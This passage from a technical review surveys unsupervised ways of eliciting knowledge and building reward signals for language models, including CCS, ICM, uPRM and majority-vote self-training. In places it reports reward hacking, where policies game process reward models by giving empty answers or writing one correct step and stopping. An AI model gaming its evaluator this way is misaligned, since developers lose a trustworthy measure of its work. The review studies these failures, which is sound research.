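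Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. (Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets.) When the prompt was filled with wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations evidently held information that its answers no longer reflected.

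CCS still used some labels. Swapping p₊ and p₋ leaves the loss unchanged, so a trained probe sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. This inflates accuracy only slightly, since a probe no better than chance would average about 52% instead of 50% on 400 test questions. But a developer with no known answers couldn't score probes this way. Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions to identify the true group, because "X and Y" can't be true more often than X alone. They also used labels to balance the datasets, and two of the models had trained on a labelled set of logical inferences.

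### Consistent features other than truth

The case for CCS was that few features of a text besides its truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) refuted this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any rule that splits the questions into two groups, such as whether they have an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 in one group, and the reverse in the other. They also proved a version for imperfect probes, using a slightly corrected loss. Replacing every p with 1 − p on any chosen set of questions leaves that loss unchanged, so any probe can be turned into one with the same loss and arbitrary answers.

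These proofs show that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can use only features that the activations represent linearly, and there is little reason to expect a model to represent whether the letter count is even. In practice, the probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distractions to film reviews that the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they put either "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of each prompt at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes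 learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Agreement with Alice meets the CCS condition perfectly, because one answer in each pair matches her opinion and the other doesn't. (The probes may only have been detecting whether the same word appeared twice, as the researchers acknowledge.)

In a third test, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her answer to the question at hand, but almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answer on new company texts. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so a developer who trained one without labels would not know whether it predicted Alice's wrong answers.

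The consistency condition may not do much. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data varies most and ignores consistency, yet its answers agreed with those of CCS far more often than their separate accuracies would predict. The contrast pairs probably help both methods by cancelling out most of what the two texts in each pair share.

Farquhar and colleagues think a model will contain many truth-like features, which counts against the reply that there will be only a few, so a person could list them and pick the right one. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. For an evaluator of work beyond human ability, the hardest feature to distinguish from the truth is what a well-informed person would believe, because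 it matches the truth on every question that people can check.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping the pairs by their prominent features and subtracting each group's own average. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this on maths problems with a professor's opinion added, and it made no appreciable difference.

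### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, proposed a stricter test of coherence in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, labels a whole dataset together and asks how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. Each item is a short text, such as a question, a proposed answer and the words "I think this Claim is", which the label "True" or "False" completes. The prompt shows the other items with their current labels. The mutual predictability of a labelled dataset D is

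P(D) = sum of ln p(label | item, all other labelled items).

Suppose there are two questions with two conflicting answers each. If ICM labels the right answers "true" and the wrong ones "false", the model might predict each label with probability 0.9, so P = 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42. But if it labels all four "true", the pattern is even easier to continue. At 0.95 each, P = 4 ln 0.95 = −0.21, which is a better score for a useless set of labels. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty I(D), which counts contradictions between labels:

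U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

A person writes the rule that defines a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same question can't both be true, and in a preference comparison, A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

The penalty is rather weak. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50, which gives the correct labels in the example a score of −21.1. The all-true labels have two contradictions, and the formula counts each one from both sides, so their score is −10.3 − 4 = −14.3, which is still higher. Wen and colleagues similarly found that maximising U left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

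The search begins with eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, which may already have a label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others. If this contradicts another label, the search tries every consistent combination for the two items and picks the one with the highest U. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U and the temperature T starts at 10 and slowly falls. This procedure, modelled on simulated annealing, often accepts reductions in U early on, so that it doesn't get stuck, and rarely does so later.

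For example, at α = 50, adding a label to which the model assigns probability 0.9 lowers U by 5.3 unless the label makes the others easier to predict. The search would keep such a label 59% of the time at the first step but only 2% of the time at the thousandth. At α = 20, the search would still keep the label 19% of the time at the thousandth step. Wen and colleagues therefore lowered α to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels. They based that choice on the search's speed, without using any correct answers.

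ICM also identifies which group is true more reliably than CCS does, because its labels are words that the model learned to use in pretraining. When all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark dropped only moderately.

### How close the labels come to human ones

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels from different sources. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. In the GSM8K task, the model judges solutions to school maths problems, and in the Alpaca task, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The CCS row gives the accuracy of a probe for which the best layer and direction were chosen using labels.

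| Source of labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |
| One crowd worker per pair | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| CCS | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |

On the first two tasks, ICM scored within about a point of training on correct labels. On Alpaca, the test compared each verdict with the majority vote of four people. ICM predicted that majority 2.5 points better than training on single votes did, but with 933 test pairs, the lead isn't conclusive.

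The researchers found these results "too good to be true" and checked for leaks by deleting the labels from the files and rerunning ICM. One of them also repeated the work with separate code on a different model. The pretrained models may also have seen the benchmarks' answers during training. Wen and colleagues point out that the models scored close to chance when asked directly, but this is weak evidence against memorisation, because ICM's premise is that a model can hold knowledge that direct questions don't bring out, and that knowledge could include memorised answers.

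The paper's best argument for using ICM on tasks beyond human ability comes from the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five people hired to do this were right 60% of the time. Models that used ICM labels and models that used correct labels were both right about 80% of the time, so human labels would have limited the evaluator's accuracy.

ICM can't find a concept that isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. This limit matters for preference labels in general. If a company wants its assistant to be unusually brief or to follow a house style, someone has to put that in the prompt or supply examples, because coherence alone won't reveal it.

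### Reward models for Claude

To try the method on production data, Wen and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of a prompt containing labelled examples, because long conversations wouldn't fit in one prompt. They split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one, relabelled the part they had left out, and repeated the process. When labels conflicted, they kept the one the model was most confident in. This is similar to ordinary self-training and has the same risk of confirming early mistakes, but the model never relabels the examples it has just trained on.

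They then used RewardBench to compare the resulting reward models with ones trained on Anthropic's human labels. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, ICM averaged 69% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. It beat training on 512 human labels by 15 points on Haiku and 6 on Sonnet.

Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM still did slightly better on Haiku but worse on Sonnet. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two difficult test sets, one of chat and one of mathematics, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to outperform human supervision once models are broadly better than people at the tasks. That's plausible, and the blog task supports it, but here the stronger model gained more from human labels.

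They also used the Sonnet reward models to train two assistants by reinforcement learning. The assistant trained without human labels scored about the same on average as the other, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Claude 4 Opus's production reward model produced the scores. It presumably learned from human labels, so the test measured how well the assistants satisfied a conventional evaluator. People also chose the standard by asking for the output that was "more helpful, harmless, and honest".

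### Moral judgments

It's less obvious that a pretrained model should contain a single coherent notion of right and wrong, since people disagree about morality much more than about arithmetic. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested ICM on moral judgments, using four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgments (for example, whether it's polite to quit a job without notice), ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time with every model. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human ones.

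The results varied widely between kinds of moral question. On common-sense judgments, ICM raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 67% to 96%. On questions about which of two situations is more pleasant, which the dataset classes as utilitarian, it raised accuracy only from 49% to 60%. The judgments came from online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset's creators had removed questions on which the workers disagreed. High accuracy therefore means that ICM recovered a consensus among these workers, but it is little evidence of how ICM would handle questions that divide them.

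Alizadeh and colleagues also checked for social bias, using statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right. Pretrained models gave the wrong verdict 12% of the time, chat models 10%, and ICM 4%. But the expected verdict on each right is the same for every group, which favours a method that looks for uniform labels, so some of ICM's improvement may come from this.

Finally, they used 4,000 ICM labels to train a reward model, had it label the rest of a set of about 199,000 judgments, and trained a second reward model on all the labels. The second model was right 71% to 75% of the time, slightly less often than one trained on human labels. Oddly, the policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against the policy trained with the human-label model, and the win rate alone doesn't explain why.

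### Unsupervised process reward models

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to individual reasoning steps in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. Their evaluator, uPRM, predicts where the first mistake in a solution occurs. They trained it on the solutions that Lightman and colleagues had collected, without using the human labels for each step.

A language model reads a solution with a "+" after each step up to the supposed mistake and a "−" after the mistake itself. The score of that position is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to those marks. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after the first, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The possible positions of the first mistake then have these probabilities:

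- step 1: 0.1
- step 2: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- step 3: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.11
- no mistake: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16

This differs from an ordinary judge in that the model scores about 13 solutions in a row, and the marks for each solution can influence its predictions for the next. A set of positions scores well if the earlier marks make the later marks easier to predict. This is like mutual predictability in ICM, but in one direction only.

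It has the same weakness, because the joint score could be high when every solution was labeled as having its first mistake at step 1, or when none was labeled as having a mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into those two categories.

To train uPRM, they took a copy of the same language model, had it propose positions, and used the joint score S as its reward. They also rewarded it for staying uncertain, so that the full objective was

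average of S + γ × (average entropy of its predictions).

Entropy is highest when the predictions are spread evenly over all positions. At γ = 1, uPRM's predictions soon became almost certain, while at γ = 9 they stayed close to uniform, so the researchers chose γ = 3, using the training curves and no labels. The runs at γ = 1 had the highest joint scores, but the researchers suspected that these runs were fitting quirks of the score. An evaluator trained on a proxy can over-optimise it, just as a policy can.

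Gadetsky and colleagues call the method fully unsupervised, but its language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had already been post-trained. They reply that this training involved no labels on reasoning steps. Even if that is true, it gives uPRM a better starting point than a purely pretrained model, which Wen and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Gadetsky and colleagues also used benchmark answers to compare two ways of turning step scores into a score for the whole solution, though the choice made little difference.

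On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, uPRM did clearly better than the same language model scoring each solution separately. F1, which combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on school mathematics and from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. uPRM still found the first mistake in only 34% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The baseline had no additional training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from scoring solutions jointly and how much came from training.

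When used to pick the best of eight solutions, uPRM averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks, and a version trained on the human step labels averaged 60.0%. These similar scores are weak evidence that uPRM matches human supervision, because the test barely separates good evaluators from mediocre ones. All ten process reward models in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while perfect selection would have scored 69.1%.

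The reinforcement learning results are more impressive. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model as the policy, training on uPRM's scores gave an average accuracy of 47.3%, compared with 43.2% for training on checked final answers. With a 7-billion-parameter version, the averages were 54.3% and 52.6%. Both policies learned to hack the evaluator trained on human step labels by giving empty or nearly empty answers, the larger within 50 training steps and the smaller after several hundred.

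These results call for caution because all of the policies were Qwen models, whose benchmark scores can rise even with random rewards, as Wen and colleagues note. There was no control run with random rewards.

Policies can hack uPRM too. After about 100 training steps, a general-purpose Qwen policy learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that there were two cases and went no further, and uPRM scored the response 0.99 out of 1. Because uPRM evaluates steps and each one written was correct, it didn't penalize the response for being incomplete.

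To find out why uPRM was harder to hack, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another evaluator in the conventional way, but on uPRM's labels instead of human ones. With this evaluator, the policy stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote the whole solution as a single long step. This suggests that the pattern of the labels, rather than the training method, determines which tricks work.

### Three stress tests

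Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks make all of these methods look better than they are. In most of these benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature, about half the answers are right, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested CCS, PCA and several kinds of prompting on Llama 3.1 models. They also tested probes trained on an easier task with known answers, identifying the larger of two numbers.

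Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, those labels go into the next prompt, and the process repeats several times. Canavan and colleagues report, citing earlier work by an overlapping team, that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. If so, most of ICM's success comes from the pretrained model and the prompt format, and the scoring function and annealing search add little.

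The researchers used labels to choose which layer to probe, picking the one where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems, and to choose each unsupervised probe's direction. A developer without labels would probably do worse.

**Prominent features.** The first dataset consisted of questions about which of two maths solutions was right, each preceded by a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, adding exclamation marks and question marks to one of the solutions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense lowered it by less than 2. On a set of political statements, nearly every method sorted by left and right even when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. This competing feature was already in the data, as it would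 be in real use, rather than added by the researchers.

**Unbalanced data.** A developer looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. CCS should do badly on such unbalanced data, because if every claim in the training data is true, every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false. Subtracting the averages then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference in wording. CCS and PCA did get much worse when all the maths solutions were right. Strangely, they did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were wrong.

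The second test in this group used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. The score was the chance that an evaluator ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75.

**Questions without answers.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with opinions on political questions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good evaluator would give the opinions scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. This share is 50% if both kinds of item have equally spread-out scores around the same average, and 80% if the maths scores have four times the variance. No method without labels on the task reached 60%,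 though some judged the maths well. Their confidence on a question was therefore little help in telling whether it had an answer.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to combine up to 256 different probes, in the hope that at least some had found the truth. On the political statements, an ensemble of PCA probes was the only method that tracked factual correctness better than political leaning. But combining the probes' votes favors whatever most of them have in common, which can easily be the prominent feature again.

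The other remedy was to add easy labels, either by training a probe on both the CCS loss and the number comparisons, or by giving more weight to probes that did well on those comparisons. These mixtures helped only sometimes. For the malware data, the number comparisons worked best alone. A probe trained only on them scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. The shortage of malicious examples couldn't affect this probe because it never trained on the commands.

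## Using a model's own agreement or confidence as the reward

ICM searches for labels that fit together and then trains an evaluator on them. A developer can instead skip the evaluator and reward the policy directly for agreeing with itself or for being confident. These intrinsic rewards don't require known correct answers, and early in training they can raise accuracy almost as much as checking answers does. But a policy can also earn them by settling on a wrong answer, and in long training runs it usually does.

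### Voting, certainty and entropy

The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. The policy answers each problem N times, and each answer gets

reward = 1 if it matches the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a policy tries the cookie problem eight times and answers 6 five times, 12 twice and 96 once. The five solutions ending in 6 get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The name comes from training on the test questions, without their answers.

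Certainty rewards measure the policy's confidence as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position t it gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability π_t(v). If the vocabulary has V tokens, then

self-certainty = average over positions of Σ (1/V) ln((1/V) / π_t(v))

negative entropy = average over positions of Σ π_t(v) ln π_t(v),

where both sums run over the whole vocabulary. Self-certainty is the KL divergence between an even spread over all tokens and the policy's actual prediction. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 prediction has a self-certainty of 0 and a negative entropy of −0.69. At 90–10 the figures are 0.51 and −0.33, and at 99–1 they are 1.61 and −0.06. Both rise with confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

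People still have to supply the questions, and majority voting works only when a program can extract the answers and compare them. Developers also usually choose the training settings and when to stop training by measuring accuracy on questions with known answers.

*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Its average accuracy on six tests was 33.2% before training and 38.3% after training on correct answers. Majority voting reached 38.1%, an entropy reward 35.7% and self-certainty 34.8%. The comparison is rather noisy, because nearly half of the gain from majority voting came from AIME 2025, a 30-question competition on which the model went from one right answer to five.

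### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what majority voting does to a single problem. They start from the RLHF objective, with its penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales. The majority answer has a reward of 1 and the others 0, so

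new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β).

Suppose β = 1 and a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. The odds of the wrong answer start at 1.5. One full update multiplies them by e, to 4.08, a probability of 80%. A second update raises its probability to 92% and a third to 97%. If the right answer had started at 60%, its probability would have risen in the same way.

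The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. The probability of the answer the policy originally favoured then approaches 1. If every update reaches the optimum, the total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update. Real updates stop short of the optimum, so convergence is slower.

By the third update in the example, the right answer is so rare that there is a 77% chance that none of eight samples includes it, so even a perfect checker would usually have nothing to reward. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of failure, in which a corrupted majority reinforces wrong answers.

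The result depends on the reference policy being updated during training. If the penalty were always measured against the original policy, the wrong answer's probability in the example would stop at 80%. The standard runs by He and colleagues used no penalty. Adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. This is unsurprising, because at that strength the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e^200.

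The theorem assumes a stable majority, which requires many samples. With eight samples and ties broken at random, the 40% answer would win the first vote about 29% of the time. He and colleagues therefore tested the theorem with 1,024 samples on each of four problems. The majority answer stayed the same, and its share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% in 50 steps. They extend the argument less formally to the entropy rewards, but it doesn't cover self-certainty, which can be high even for an answer the policy rarely gives.

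### Rise and collapse

He and colleagues then took a pretrained Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it on about 17,000 maths problems. With majority voting as the reward, accuracy on three competitions at first matched or beat the accuracy from training on correct answers, but later fell while the reward kept climbing. They tried five intrinsic rewards and varied four settings for each, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Combining the most stable settings for majority voting delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

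Training collapsed sooner with more votes per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 votes and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole first pass. More votes identify the policy's most likely answer more reliably, and according to the theorem, training amplifies this answer whether or not it is right.

The rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the policy learned to write very short answers, because each added token lowers that probability. At 90% per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer 0.00003. The entropy rewards average over tokens, so the policy raised them by adding repetitive, predictable text. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.

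*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives more direct evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse. Training on majority labels improved the policy and then rapidly made it worse, but training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong labels. They needed the correct answers to do this, so the experiment helps explain the collapse but doesn't offer a way to prevent it without ground-truth labels.

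The number of training problems also mattered. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but those with 512 or more collapsed. Training on the 40 questions of another competition, AMC 2023, was also stable and raised accuracy on AIME 2024. Using TTRL on a small test set therefore seems fairly safe, at least for a few hundred steps.

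The researchers also propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. They define the collapse step as the step when fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the true ones. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more. Finding the collapse step for all seven took 662 training steps and about a fifth as many generated tokens as training on correct answers.

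This result is promising, but three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted 112 to 195 steps, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no correct answers, but they define it by comparing the rewards with true ones. A developer without labels would have to watch for another sign of collapse, such as near-total agreement among the policy's answers.

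### How training on one problem affects the others

Training a policy with majority voting can make it much more accurate than its original majority vote. He et al. applied TTRL to the 30 questions of AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Its average accuracy on those questions reached 68.1%, while a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original model scored 50.8%. This gain is possible only because training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. If problems didn't affect each other, the policy could only learn to give its original most common answer to each problem every time.

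A policy can improve even when nearly all the votes are wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong and trained on its votes. After 100 steps, every majority label was wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had gone up. In a smaller experiment, they trained on single problems with mostly wrong rewards, and the policy learned to solve two other problems. Those two problems were favourable cases, because training on them directly had also led the policy to the right answer.

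*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A training step adds up the updates from a batch of problems, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they point the same way across problems. In a batch of B problems, the combined size of unrelated errors grows in proportion to √B, while the useful signal, which the problems share, grows in proportion to B, so quadrupling a large batch doubles the combined error and quadruples the signal.

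In one batch of 256 problems, the majority answer was wrong on 76. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the batch update still made a correct response more likely on 82% of those problems. Across five models, they found that the average update from majority voting pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement error.

Flipping 30% of the correct-answer rewards at random made the average update 60% smaller but left its direction unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule, which reversed the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, changed its direction. Random and patterned errors in human preference labels differ in a similar way, though this result concerns single updates. Over a full run, training on correct answers still gave better final results.

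Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how problems that start with unrelated errors can later collapse together. His model has N yes-or-no problems. Each problem has its own parameter, and all of them also depend on one shared parameter, with a strength λ. In a language model, the shared parameter could be a preference for a certain number, or for short answers. If a problem's current probability of "yes" is p, a vote among three samples pulls it towards its majority answer with an average strength of

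F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This pull is positive towards "yes" and negative towards "no". Its size peaks at 0.096, when the majority answer has a probability of 79%.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% on half the problems and "no" a probability of 60% on the other half. The two halves pull the shared parameter in opposite directions with equal strength, 0.048, so it doesn't move. If sampling noise then shifts every problem slightly towards "yes", the first half rises to 62% "yes" and its pull grows to 0.056, while the second half falls to 58% "no" and its pull shrinks to 0.039. The shared parameter therefore moves further towards "yes", which increases the imbalance.

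If both halves had started at 90%, a similar nudge would have shrunk the imbalance by weakening the pull toward "yes" and strengthening the pull toward "no". The problems are vulnerable only until their majority answers pass 79%.

The number of problems decides how long this takes. Each problem's own parameter changes only when that problem comes up, so in a larger set it changes more slowly. The shared parameter changes at every step, so any imbalance grows at the same speed however many problems there are. With more problems, the imbalance has longer to grow before they all become confident. Collapse begins at about

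N = 2.6 / (λ² ln(0.096 / F at the start)),

where Ding fitted the constant 2.6 to simulations. With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. Above that number, every problem converged on the same answer. The reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

These figures resemble the threshold that He and colleagues found, but Ding chose λ freely, so the match isn't evidence for the theory. Ding ran a better test on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, which had to compare the sums of two groups of digits. Collapse became more common as the number of problems increased. It never occurred when Ding removed the shared direction by design, and it returned when he put that direction back.

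The theory was much worse at predicting whether a given network would collapse. A simulation based on measurements taken before training was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network with a predicted risk of almost zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding tried rewarding the network for keeping "yes" and "no" in balance, but it learned a different arbitrary rule and accuracy still fell to chance. The theory plausibly explains why more problems make collapse more likely, but it doesn't yet provide a way to prevent it. Ding didn't test any pretrained language models.

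### When random rewards work too

Shao and colleagues (2025) found that some models improve even when rewards are random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 test. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewards for incorrect answers or for formatting alone also helped, with the Qwen model gaining the most.

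A 20-point gain from an intrinsic reward on that model and test may therefore reflect only abilities that almost any training would have brought out.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how much each update can change the policy. They think clipping favours habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code. Others think the model saw the test questions in pretraining, which is called contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. On a test free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

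*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations and argues that stronger models benefit more. A strong Llama model gained from random rewards, while a weaker Qwen model that may have been contaminated did not. This suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce the gains, but it may still contribute, because the Llama model's predecessors had also seen the test.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) avoided contamination by using newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more specialised data. Both versions trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. Everything else was identical,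 so the difference must come from the models.

Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. With the instruction also removed, no run got above 23%. This suggests that training can bring out a way of working the model already had, even without a real question.

The most striking of these results come from the best runs. In one run with responses from the earlier version, for example, the later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain across runs was only 4.5 points. A developer would need correct answers to know which run to keep.

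Several controls can separate the effect of a reward from the effect of training itself. Researchers can repeat the training with random rewards or with rewards for formatting alone, report the average of several runs, test models from other families, and use questions written after the model's pretraining.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) includes a control that rewards only formatting. In the main method, the model writes its own problems from a one-line description of a topic, then trains on the majority vote of its answers. On three-digit multiplication, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% with majority voting, but only to 82.6% with the formatting reward. On linear equations, it rose from 44.0% to 60.0% with majority voting and to 55.3% with the formatting reward. The votes seem to have mattered a lot for multiplication, but most of the gain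 on linear equations might have come without them.

Wilson and colleagues' measurements are the best evidence that majority voting does more than random rewards. Random rewards have no direction on average, whereas the majority-vote updates lined up with updates from correct answers, including in two Llama models. The measurements don't show how much of a benchmark gain depends on the votes. The experiment with 32 wrong majorities had no random-reward control either, so its gains might have depended little on the votes.

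### Rewards from easier checks and held-back text

He et al. argue that lasting progress needs rewards from outside the policy. One source is a task that is hard to solve but easy to check. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, a player asked to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 has to search for 3 × 7 + 5, but checking that answer takes one line of arithmetic.

In one study, two small Qwen models trained on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, each judging its own solutions and receiving those verdicts as its reward. This raised accuracy much more than an entropy reward did. The verdicts became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the policy learned to exploit them, and then partly recovered. Performance also depended on how the prompt asked the model to check its solutions. The pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with only one of two prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions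 succeeded with both, its accuracy rising from just over 60% to more than 80%. Choosing a prompt that works requires puzzles with known results.

He and colleagues count this as an external reward because checking is easier than solving. They also argue that external checks stay reliable as the policy improves, since a compiler doesn't get worse when the programs get better. That argument is good for compilers, but it doesn't apply to a policy's own verdicts, which change as the policy trains. One arithmetic puzzle is weak evidence that such verdicts would be reliable on other tasks.

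Programs that check results exactly, like those used in RLVR, are more dependable. For example, a program can test a proposed integral numerically. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu et al., 2026) combines such a check with voting. The policy's most common answer earns a reward only if the proof checker Lean verifies it. If Lean's check is inconclusive, the method ignores the majority answer and gives the other answers rewards that average zero, so it never reinforces an unproven majority.

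Such checks need a precise statement of what counts as success. In mathematics, a person or program has to translate the question into formal language, and a mistranslation can make a proof worthless. In programming, Chen and colleagues' self-questioning method has the policy write five tests for each problem it invents. If a test is wrong, the method rewards the policy for matching the mistake. Accuracy on 123 competition problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%, or about nine more problems, but this task had no formatting control.

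Rewards can also come from text that the policy hasn't seen yet, which is in enormous supply. The developer hides the next part of a document, lets the policy reason about what comes next, and rewards it for predicting the real continuation. In one variant, the reward is how much the reasoning improves the prediction. For example, reasoning that raises the probability of the true next word from 20% to 40% supplies one bit of information.

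Rewards based on predicting held-back text are outside the policy's control, but they measure whether it can predict what somebody wrote. If a page contains a common mistake, the policy gets a higher reward for predicting the mistake than for correcting it. He et al. describe several methods of this kind but test none of them. They argue for held-back text on the grounds that there is so much of it, and don't show that using it avoids collapse.

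## Checking evaluators when few or no answers are known

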